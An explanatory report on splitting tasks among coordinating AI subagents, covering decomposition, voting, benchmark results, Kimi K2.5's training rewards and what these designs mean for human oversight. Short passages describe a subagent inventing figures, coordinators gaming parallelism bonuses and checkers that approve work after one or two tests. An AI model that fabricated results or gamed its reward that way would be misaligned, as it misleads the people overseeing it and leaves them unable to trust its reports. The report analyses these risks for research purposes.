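# Splitting hard problems among cooperating AI subagents: what it adds to capability and what it does to human oversight

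## Agents, subagents and oversight: the basic ideas

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models, often copies of a single model, working on one task. In the most common design, one model divides the task, hands the parts to others and assembles their results. By October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had built this design into their products, as the testing company Vals AI noted in *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). Developers use it for jobs too long or too broad for one model, such as searching hundreds of documents or writing a large program. The people responsible for such a system must follow several lines of work instead of one.

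### What an agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and developers pay for models by the token. A model on its own can only write, but it becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web for a company's annual report, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as more text. Engineers call this request a tool call. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

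Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Others use it more broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train groups of agents, Zhang (2026) uses it for all the tools, prompts and software that turn a model into a product.

Everything the model takes into account at a given step has to fit into its context window, including the task, the instructions, the model's own earlier writing and the result of every tool call. *Delegent* (Lin, 2026) points out that the agent re-reads all of this at every step. Windows are large but finite. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives 262,144 tokens as the longest sequence in one stage of the model's training. Problems can start well before a window is full. Anthropic's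 *Building multi-agent systems* warns that answers can get worse as the context grows, especially when it fills with material from an earlier part of the job that is irrelevant to the current part.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript is the stored record of a run, and contains the chain of thought, the messages, the tool calls and their results. People who want to know what an agent did usually start with the transcript.

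Developers improve agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Early rewards were based on human preferences. Zhang describes how developers later used ratings by other AI models, then checks against known right answers, then rewards for long runs of tool use. The usual algorithm in the multi-agent work that Zhang surveys is group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If eight attempts average 0.6 and one of them scores 0.8, that attempt counts as 0.2 above average (before some rescaling), and training reinforces every choice the model made in it, including any wasted searches.

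### One task, done two ways

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system which of twenty companies raised their research spending last year, and by how much. A single agent can check the companies one by one. If each company takes six steps and adds 10,000 tokens of filings and web pages to the context, the run lasts 120 steps and ends with 200,000 tokens in the context, nearly all of them about companies the agent has already dealt with.

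The agent can also act as a coordinator. It starts five subagents and gives each four companies. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, usually with a fresh context that holds little more than its instructions. Each of the five works through 24 steps, collects 40,000 tokens of material and sends back a few lines of figures and sources. The coordinator combines the five short reports into one table without ever reading the filings.

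Decomposition is dividing a task into subtasks whose results combine into a result for the whole. The execution tree is the record of who delegated what to whom; here it has the coordinator at the root and five branches. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must come one after another. If the subagents work at the same time, it shrinks from 120 steps to about 26: one to hand out the work, 24 for the research and one to combine the reports. The total work does not shrink, and in practice token use usually grows.

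The arithmetic ignores possible links between the companies. Suppose company 7 bought company 15 halfway through the year, so that part of company 15's research spending appears in company 7's accounts. A single agent that reaches company 15 still has company 7's filing in its context and may notice the overlap. When the work is split, the second subagent reads about the purchase, but the fourth handles company 15. Unless the second subagent reports the purchase, the coordinator counts some of the money twice. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the design, because anything one subagent learns that matters to another has to pass through the coordinator, and important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

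### Three arrangements with one name

People use "multi-agent" for at least three different arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

One is repetition, which does not divide the task. Five agents each research all twenty companies without contact, and a program takes the figure that most of them report for each company. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the commercial example of Grok 4 Heavy, an xAI system that started several instances and set them all to the same task. Repetition with a vote evens out chance errors. It does not relieve the crowded context, since each agent still accumulates 200,000 tokens, and if all five rely on the same misleading press release, the majority figure will be wrong too.

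In the coordinator design, agents pass work down the tree and reports back up. Each subagent gets one bounded job and stops once it has reported. Some developers choose the subagents before the run. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "agent swarm" as a system in which the coordinator creates subagents during the run and chooses each one's role, underlying model, tools and starting context. In the twenty-company example, the coordinator might create a sixth subagent if it finds that some of the filings are in Japanese.

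Peers, by contrast, can talk to each other. Rijo (2026), in *Agent team*, describes a group of agents that claim tasks from a shared list and exchange messages directly, usually under a lead agent. The agent that discovers the purchase of company 15 could then tell the agent assigned to that company. The term is not used consistently, though. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns uses "agent teams" for workers that stay active through many assignments but cannot easily share what they find along the way. It has a separate category, "shared state", for agents that read and write a common store without a coordinator. Zhang counts six layouts and adds that working products typically combine two or three.

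Groups of AI agents can already do large jobs without close supervision. In 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 instances of the company's model Claude to work in parallel on a shared codebase to write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

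### From written roles to trained delegation

For the first few years, people made most of the decisions about how to divide work among agents. MetaGPT, a framework from 2023, assigned copies of a model the roles of product manager, architect and engineer, and fixed the order in which they passed on their documents. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Research, which sends several agents to investigate a question, still depended on elaborate prompts. According to Epoch AI, these prompts set roles such as "search subagent" and "citations subagent" and specified how many agents to start. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication when one careful prompt would usually do, but he changed his mind in June 2025 after reading Anthropic's account of Claude Research. He had already found a simpler version in Claude Code, Anthropic's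 programming agent, which passed some research tasks to a "sub-agent" through a tool call.

On August 22, 2025, Epoch AI forecast that this stage would not last. It compared the hand-written roles to telling a model to "think step by step", which better training had made unnecessary. It expected laboratories to spend some of their growing computing power on training copies of a model to work together, so that they would learn to avoid interfering with each other and not start fifty agents for a simple job. The right number of subagents also depends on details that a prompt writer cannot know in advance, so the decision is better left to an agent working on the task. Epoch AI said it would not be surprised by major announcements "in the next year or two".

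The forecast first clearly came true less than six months later, in February 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi Team published an agent swarm whose coordinator had learned through reinforcement learning whether, when and how to split up work. Moonshot was not one of the companies whose hiring Epoch AI had cited as an early sign of this. Two of those companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 Zhang could not determine whether they train their models to coordinate. The public material on Codex and Claude Code describes agents working in parallel but does not disclose how the models were trained to do so, if they were.

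Written instructions have also lasted better than the forecast implied. Lin's Delegent, from November 2026, has an expensive model pass easy subtasks to a small, cheap one. Lin trained neither model, and most of the savings come from a short instruction. Elsewhere, hand-built roles are indeed disappearing, but a single agent is replacing them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised business customers to merge many of their specialist subagents into one agent, which had frequently given better results in its comparisons, often at lower cost. One company had put about a dozen specialists inside a customer-facing agent and found that they slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work in fresh contexts and for cases where a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills. Its advice comes from customer-facing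 business software, so it may not apply to a week-long research project.

### What human oversight requires

Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) similarly defines oversight as the capacity to "monitor, interpret, and intervene". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when their judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. To intervene, people need both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. The EU's AI Act has a similar list for AI systems it classes as high-risk, requiring that the people in charge be able to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output correctly, override that output and bring the system to a safe halt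 (European Commission, *Article 14* page).

An overseer can lack any one of the three abilities while having the other two. An analyst who receives only the finished table of twenty companies cannot see the work behind it. Another can read all six transcripts but cannot judge whether a figure for research spending includes the company that the firm acquired in June. A third spots the double counting, but only an hour after the coordinator has sent the table to a client. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers must also be willing to do the job diligently. Gaube and colleagues regard an illusion of control as the most serious outcome, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

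Anthropic acknowledges in its article on trustworthy agents that subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that is no longer a single visible sequence of steps. Claude Code's Plan Mode partly addresses this by showing the user the whole plan for approval before anything happens. An analyst could use such a plan to check that the five batches cover all twenty companies, but it would not mention the purchase of company 15, because no agent would have opened a filing yet.

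The volume of work that agents produce also makes human oversight harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Spending ten minutes reading each of Carlini's sessions would take more than 300 hours. Carlini instead relied on automated tests to keep the agents on course.

Dividing a task can also make oversight easier. Few analysts will read a transcript of 120 steps, but many would check one subagent's four figures against four filings, and they could then trace a wrong figure to the branch of the tree that produced it. Any such system raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether dividing the task adds ability beyond what a single agent could achieve with the same resources. The second is whether people can still oversee the result.

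## Which problems can be divided, and why dividing them helps

How well a problem can be divided depends on two properties. The first is dependence, or how much one subtask needs the results of another, which limits how much work can be done in parallel. The second is shared context, or how much background the agents must have in common to do their parts well, which determines how much the system loses when each agent sees only part of the material.

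Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, represent this as a graph. Each step of a finished run is a point, and an arrow links an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. When a single arrow is the only connection between two regions of the graph, they call it a bridge edge and recommend dividing the work there, because little information has to pass between the two parts.

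In the twenty-company search, the steps spent on each company form a cluster, and normally one arrow leads from each cluster to the final table. Each of these arrows is a bridge. If company 7 bought company 15, another arrow runs between their clusters. Three arrows then link the two clusters and the table, and cutting any one of them leaves all three parts connected, so none of these arrows is a bridge. Under this rule, the agent that builds the table should also research those two companies.

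### Four problems compared

Apart from such cases, a wide search is easy to divide. A subagent needs little more than a definition of research spending and a format for its answer. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on research tasks and scored each report by the share of an expert's criteria it met. A single agent met 51.5%, and a system that started subagents only at predicted bridge edges met 55.2%. The difference was larger on a set of everyday tasks, where the single agent scored 53.6 points and the system scored 71.8.

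Other problems are chains of dependent clues. To find the birthplace of the architect of the library that holds a certain manuscript, an agent must first identify the library, then the architect. Each search depends heavily on the one before, but only a name has to pass between them. Using a new subagent for each clue would keep every context short but save no time, and misidentifying the library would invalidate every later step. If the first search finds three plausible libraries, the later agents also need to know how plausible each one is, so the shared context grows.

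The benefit of splitting work on a large codebase depends heavily on how it is split. Anthropic advises developers to divide the work by the context each part needs, not by type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the reasoning behind the code in its context. Two agents can build a website's pages and its server in parallel if they start from a fixed specification of how the pages and server communicate. When Anthropic instead gave agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

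Yuan and colleagues also had agents write whole code repositories from a single requirements document. One agent's code passed 48.7% of the tests on average. Three general-purpose multi-agent methods scored between 41.0% and 47.4%, and the bridge-edge system scored 49.2%, about the same as the single agent. Carlini's compiler shows that sixteen agents can write a very large program together, but a compiler has an unusually precise specification, and Carlini had automated tests to catch changes that broke the program.

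In the last case, every step of a plan alters the next, so agents cannot work on the steps in parallel. Nobody can work on move 40 of a chess game before move 39. Agents can still divide the work by taking turns, but whether one can take over from another depends on how compactly the first can describe the situation. A chess position fits in a line of text and contains nearly everything a newcomer needs to know. In a negotiation, the newcomer would also need to know what each side has hinted at and refused.

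### A fresh context for each part

Dividing such a chain can still help, because each agent starts with an uncluttered context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs this benefit against the drawback of handoffs. In its model, the chance of a mistake at each step rises with the amount of text in the context, but every handoff to a new agent loses some information.

The paper's example is a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. A fresh agent gets a transaction wrong about 1% of the time. A single agent processing the whole ledger reaches an error rate of 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff reduces reliability by about 2%. Let λ be the rise in error per token of context, k the tokens added per step, s the length of the handoff note in tokens, and h the reliability lost per handoff. Using a new agent for every step is more reliable than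 using one agent throughout once the number of steps exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk). Here that threshold is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. On long ledgers, the best share for each agent is √(2h/(λk)), or about 4.5 transactions. If accuracy did not fall as context grew, handoffs would only reduce reliability.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They used measurements of context effects and handoff losses to predict that agents with five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The divided system outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover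 at about 10 remains untested.

A separate test of the same model provides a clue to what goes wrong in a long context. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. The rate of wrong answers barely rose, from 5.5% at the shortest length to 6% at the longest. But at the longest length the model left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, usually after calculating the right number. The instruction to include that line was at the top of the context, far from the question. Repeating it next to the question might fix the problem with less compute than a subagent would use, though Anchan and Sen did not try this.

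A single agent can also divide a problem by clearing its own context between parts and keeping only a summary. In Anchan and Sen's model, this has the same benefit and the same handoff loss as using a second agent. A fresh context doesn't help a language model that cannot do the individual steps. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which agents had to trace investors' transactions through long price tables. A division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but raised the older GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6.

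Splitting a task among agents usually uses more tokens overall, even though each agent has a shorter history to re-read at every step. Over 120 steps, a single agent re-reads earlier steps 7,140 times in total, while five agents with 24 steps each do so 1,380 times. But Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate background material, exchange messages and write summaries.

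### Time and the critical path

The time saved by parallel work depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Suppose a job has five independent subtasks of 20 steps each, plus 10 steps in which the coordinator hands out the work and combines the results. Done in sequence, the job takes 5 × 20 + 10 = 110 steps. With five subagents working at once, the critical path is 20 + 10 = 30 steps, so the job finishes 3.7 times as fast, although the agents still perform 110 steps between them. If one subtask unexpectedly needs 50 steps, the critical path doubles to 60, and the other four subagents are idle for 30 of those steps.

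In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much adding processors can speed it up. The coordinator's 10 steps are one eleventh of this job, so no number of subagents could make it more than 11 times as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of language models follow the classical laws of distributed computing, and that the structure of the task sets the limits.

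The coordinator's share of the work also tends to grow with the team. Suppose it needs two steps per subagent, one to write the instructions and one to read the report, and the other 100 steps divide evenly among any number of subagents. Five subagents take 30 steps, as before. Seven take about 28, ten take 30 again, and twenty take 45. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point in web application development, where tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total token use kept growing. Token use doesn't measure whether the applications got better.

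According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems in practice often take longer than a single agent because they do much more work, and the main benefit of running agents in parallel is thoroughness.

### Repeated attempts and small checks

More agents can also make a result more reliable. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If three agents try each step independently and the majority answer is used, a step succeeds when at least two agents are right. The probability of that is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 0.9997. Over 1,000 steps, that gives a 74% chance of success for three times the work.

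The vote has to come after every step. If three agents each did the whole job alone, all three would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere, leaving no correct final result to vote for. Small steps let the system remove an error before the next step builds on it.

The 74% assumes that the three agents err independently, but copies of one model often do not. Anchan and Sen analyse a simple case in which all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong, on a fraction ρ of the steps. With ρ at 10%, the chance of finishing the 1,000 steps falls from 74% to 28%. Even an unlimited number of voters would raise it only to 37%, because voting cannot correct an error that every agent makes. Voting can also be less accurate than asking one agent. If the right answer to some step comes up only 40% of the time and the agents otherwise agree on one wrong answer, a majority of three is right 35% of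 the time.

Voting is also useless if nobody knows the right steps, because agents may carry out every step of a bad plan perfectly. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, and two good solutions to a programming problem rarely match word for word.

When nobody knows the solution to a problem, variety of approaches matters more than agreement. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard research-level mathematics problems to agents running GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. Independent agents solved 35% and a team of four solved 57%. Lattimer and colleagues observed that a simple system tends to get stuck in one line of reasoning. They built an organisation that works in phases, exploring alternative approaches and having a team check each promising answer. It solved 78%, which is only five more problems than the team of four solved.

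A separate checking agent can replace a vote. If a step fails 5% of the time, a checker catches 80% of the failures, and a retry is as good as the first attempt, the error rate falls to 1.2%. If half the failures have a cause that also affects the checker, and it misses all of those, the rate falls only to 3.1%. Anchan and Sen suspect that a checker with a fresh context shares fewer errors than an agent reviewing its own work, but they have not tested this. Anthropic recommends such checkers because they need little background. For example, an agent can run a program's tests without knowing how the program was written. Checkers most often fail by running only one or two tests and approving the work when those pass.

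### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took small steps and voting to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models solved it reliably with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

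Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the general procedure, the previous move and the current position of all the disks, and returned its move and the resulting position. The next agent started from that move and position, with no earlier history. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length before it answers.

For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to lead by k votes with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy and a margin of three, the vote would pick the wrong answer about once in a million moves, leaving a 34% chance of a perfect run. A margin of four would raise that chance to 99%. The model's short answers were in fact wrong only about once in a thousand,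 so a margin of three was enough. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

Giving each agent several moves would have made voting much more expensive. Votes counted as equal only if they matched exactly, and two agents are less likely to produce the same sequence of moves the longer it is. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

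The system also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, and in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the agents had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer eventually won, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

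The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a complete procedure, in which the agent either moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise or makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step has one correct move, so a program can check the agent's answer by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues knew all the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the model's accuracy before the run. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test reliable execution.

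The handoffs lost nothing either, because the positions of the twenty disks describe the situation completely. Anchan and Sen calculate that in a run of a million steps, the loss per handoff must be around one in a million or less, however good the voting is. A written summary of a legal dispute or a half-finished program would probably lose far more.

Meyerson and colleagues present their result as evidence about carrying out a plan and leave finding one to future work. They took a first step toward finding plans with multiplication, where agents proposed ways to split a problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every tested multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether important problems outside arithmetic and puzzles can be broken into such small, reliable steps.

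### Gains and losses on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and crafting objects in Minecraft. All systems had the same tools and instructions, and matched computing budgets.

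The independent agents in this study had no contact with each other, and a program joined their outputs without a vote. In the centralized teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. Decentralized teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct contact between subagents. The table gives each team's extra turns of reasoning and its change in score relative to a single agent. The last column measures wasted work and is discussed below.

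| Arrangement | Extra turns | Financial analysis | Minecraft crafting | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 58% | +57% | −70% | 17.2× |
| Centralized | 285% | +81% | −50% | 4.4× |
| Decentralized | 263% | +75% | −42% | 7.8× |
| Hybrid | 515% | +73% | −39% | 5.1× |

In the financial tasks, one subagent could look into regulation and news, another into company filings, and a third into the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The single agent worked through the same sources one by one and did not examine any of them in enough depth. With a coordinator, average success rose from 35% to 63%.

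The crafting task had no comparable parts to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks of diorite in the grid. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The team had the same token budget as the single agent, so every message left fewer tokens for reasoning. That budget averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and the losses might be smaller with a larger one.

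Results on the other benchmarks fell between these extremes. In web research, agents that debated as peers did 9% better than a single agent, and agents that worked independently did 35% worse. In software repair, all four kinds of team did somewhat worse than a single agent. The average effect of using a team across all the benchmarks was −0.3%, because the large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

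Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This complicates the contrast between finance and crafting. The single agent solved 35% of the financial tasks and 57% of the crafting tasks, so some of the loss in crafting may reflect how well one agent already did. But a low single-agent score does not guarantee that a team will help. Single agents solved only 34% of the command-line tasks, and centralized teams still did 19% worse. The evidence for the 45% threshold also weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six benchmarks.

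Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the transcripts, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks overall, compared with 53% for a single agent, so their error amplification figure of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues measured failed tasks instead, teams multiplied errors by only about 1.1 to 1.3. The transcript figures also did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other features of the teams.

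Coordinators reduced omissions. Independent agents overlooked facts already established in the task 24.1% of the time, while centralized teams did so 8.3% of the time because their coordinator compared the agents' reports before combining them. But the extra communication channels in hybrid teams led to other errors. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4% of hybrid runs and only 1.8% of centralized ones.

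With newer models, whether multiple agents help still depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026. A single agent completed 77.1% of a set of command-line tasks, while the three general-purpose multi-agent methods completed 69.1% to 73.1%. On research and everyday tasks, most of the multi-agent methods did better than the single agent.

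The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridge edges on average, enough for three or four separate parts. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the bridge-edge system scored highest on them, 71.8, with a limit of four agents. With a limit of six, it scored 64.0 and used nearly twice as many tokens. Finding the bridges in advance is difficult because the full graph exists only after the work is done. Cutting where there was no bridge appeared to do more harm than missing a real one, since it could leave a subagent waiting for information that never came.

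## Training a coordinator over fixed subagents

A coordinator has to guess where best to divide a task, but developers can improve its guesses by training it on the results of earlier runs.

In a scripted workflow, a programmer decides in advance how to divide the work, as in MetaGPT's split between product manager, architect and engineer. Many newer coordinators decide this during the run, using general ability and a written prompt. In learned delegation, the coordinator also decides during the run, but training has shaped how it does so.

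Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the clearest published example, has two tools for delegating. One creates a subagent from a name and a written description of its role. The other sends the subagent a task and returns a single message when the subagent has finished. Because the model delegates by writing text into tool calls, developers can train it to delegate much as they train a model to search the web.

Written instructions can still affect how a trained coordinator divides work. In one demonstration in *Kimi K2.5*, a user supplied 32 videos that made up a 24-hour recording of someone playing a computer game, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The coordinator started 32 subagents, one per video, and later nine more to cut clips. In its chain of thought, it mentioned a rule in an instruction file about using parallel subagents for large videos, so it did not arrive at that division unaided.

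### Five decisions

In a survey, Zhang splits a coordinator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, who should do the work, what to tell them, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Zhang records these decisions in an "orchestration trace", a graph of all the events in a run. Each message, tool call, new subagent and returned report is a point, and arrows show which events depended on which. An execution tree, by contrast, shows only the delegation.

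In the twenty-company search, the coordinator first decides whether to use subagents. It might give the companies with simple English filings to a cheap model and the Japanese ones to a stronger model. It has to tell each subagent what counts as research spending, and perhaps tell it to look out for acquisitions. When two reports conflict, it must choose one or investigate. If three figures are still missing, it has to decide whether to keep looking or send the table as it is.

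By May 2026, researchers had developed ways to train the first four decisions. For example, a system called Puppeteer learned which agent to call next, using a component that estimated how well the run would turn out. Another, C3, estimated the value of a message by substituting other messages and measuring how the result changed.

The background that a coordinator gives its subagents can matter a good deal. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied this background while keeping the subagents' model, tools and standing instructions the same. It used 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The system answered 86% correctly when subagents received only their task, 84% when they received the coordinator's whole history, and 96% when the coordinator selected the relevant parts. The gap between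 86% and 96% is only five answers, but the result fits the earlier evidence that handoffs lose information and long contexts cause mistakes.

However, in the survey's collection of 84 works as of May 4, 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained a coordinator to decide when to stop. The collection was selective, so a method may have existed outside it. In the collected works, runs ended when an outside check confirmed the right answer or when they reached a fixed limit on steps. An analyst's table has no such check, and a fixed limit can end the search one filing too early or let it run for thirty steps after the last useful one. Zhang suggests adding a "stop" action and training it on the quality of the result minus a penalty for the work done.

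Zhang also found no work that trained a system to respond well when a person intervenes mid-run. Developers of commercial products treat such intervention as important, but they have to support it in the software around the model.

### Working out who deserves the reward

Credit assignment means working out which agent's decisions deserve reward or blame for a shared result. Suppose a grader checks only whether the system names the company with the largest increase in research spending. Four subagents research their companies properly. The fifth cannot open its filings and makes up figures for its four companies. The final answer is still correct, because the right company is not one of those four and the made-up figures are too small to change the result. If training rewards every agent for that answer, it reinforces making up figures as well as doing the research. If the coordinator instead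 misreads the table and names the wrong company, penalizing every agent also discourages the careful research.

Longer runs make the problem worse. Zhang points out that a K2.5 run can take 1,500 steps, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one of them. A warning that the plan cannot work gets the same credit as a routine search, even though it may rescue the whole run. The decision to start a subagent is even harder to judge, because a successful run does not show whether the coordinator would have succeeded alone.

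Moonshot's Kimi Team simplified the problem by freezing the subagents, which run on saved versions of the model. Training adjusts only the coordinator, which receives the subagents' reports as it would receive a web page. In the twenty-company search, the coordinator takes only two of the 122 steps, so training has to divide the reward over just those two. Training also cannot teach the fifth subagent to invent figures.

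Freezing the subagents also makes training more stable. If they were learning too, instructions that worked well at one point in training might work badly later. To save computing power, the Kimi Team first trained the coordinator with small models as subagents and then switched to larger ones.

Freezing the subagents removes only some of the difficulty. A good division of the problem can still earn a low reward because a subagent happened to fail, and averaging this out takes many attempts. These use a lot of compute because each one runs a whole team. Freezing also doesn't show whether the coordinator needed any subagents.

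The main drawback is that the subagents do not improve. In the example of company 7, which bought company 15, the subagent that reads about the purchase cannot learn to report it unprompted, so the coordinator has to learn to ask every subagent about acquisitions. Zhang calls training the coordinator alone the cheapest and most common approach. Training the subagents as well, the subject of the next section, could teach them to write better reports, but it brings back the problem of dividing the credit.

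### How Moonshot trained K2.5

The Kimi Team began with artificial tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources. Others required analyzing long documents, downloading many files, or pursuing several lines of reasoning that the coordinator had to combine at the end. The task prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, but parallel work was usually the best way to finish.

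The coordinator attempted each task several times, and training reinforced the choices in attempts with above-average rewards. The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel is a bonus for starting subagents, and r_finish is a bonus for subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count.

Suppose an untrained coordinator succeeds 50% of the time when it works alone and 40% when it delegates, because it writes poor instructions. If its only reward were 1 for each success, it would learn to work alone and would never get the practice it needs to delegate well. The Kimi Team calls this "serial collapse". A bonus of 0.2 for starting subagents raises the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the coordinator keeps delegating and its instructions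 can improve.

A coordinator could collect that bonus by starting dozens of subagents without dividing the task sensibly, a failure that the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The bonus for completed subtasks counteracts this, since subagents with vague or impossible assignments rarely finish them. But a coordinator could presumably still earn both bonuses by asking each subagent for something trivial, such as today's date.

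The Kimi Team therefore reduced both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted. In the example, the coordinator keeps delegating only if delegation succeeds more than 50% of the time by then. Zhang warns that a coordinator can go back to working alone as the bonuses shrink, but says that removing them gradually makes this less likely. Moonshot has not published how quickly it reduced the weights.

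Zhang's survey describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedups, but the Kimi Team's own report describes it as a reward for starting subagents. A coordinator can exploit a reward for starting subagents much more easily, which makes the other bonus and the fading more important.

During training, the coordinator's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose together. That fits the Kimi Team's explanation, but the report doesn't include a run with one of the bonuses removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. None of the three parts of the reward encourages the coordinator to divide work in a way that a person could easily follow.

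### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team also had to decide how to limit the length of a run. A limit on total steps would give the coordinator no reason to work in parallel, because five subagents with 20 steps each use as many steps as one agent with 100. The team instead limited critical steps, a count based on the critical path. It treats a run as a series of stages. In each stage the coordinator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

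critical steps = Σₜ [ S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ]

S_main(t) is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes.

Suppose the coordinator takes one step and starts three subagents, which take 8, 12 and 20 steps. The stage takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps. If the coordinator divides the same 40 steps more evenly, into 13, 13 and 14, the stage takes 1 + 14 = 15. The agents do 41 steps of work in both cases. Under a limit of 60 critical steps, the coordinator could complete only two of the uneven stages but four of the even ones. The limit therefore gives the coordinator an incentive to find the longest subtask and divide it further.

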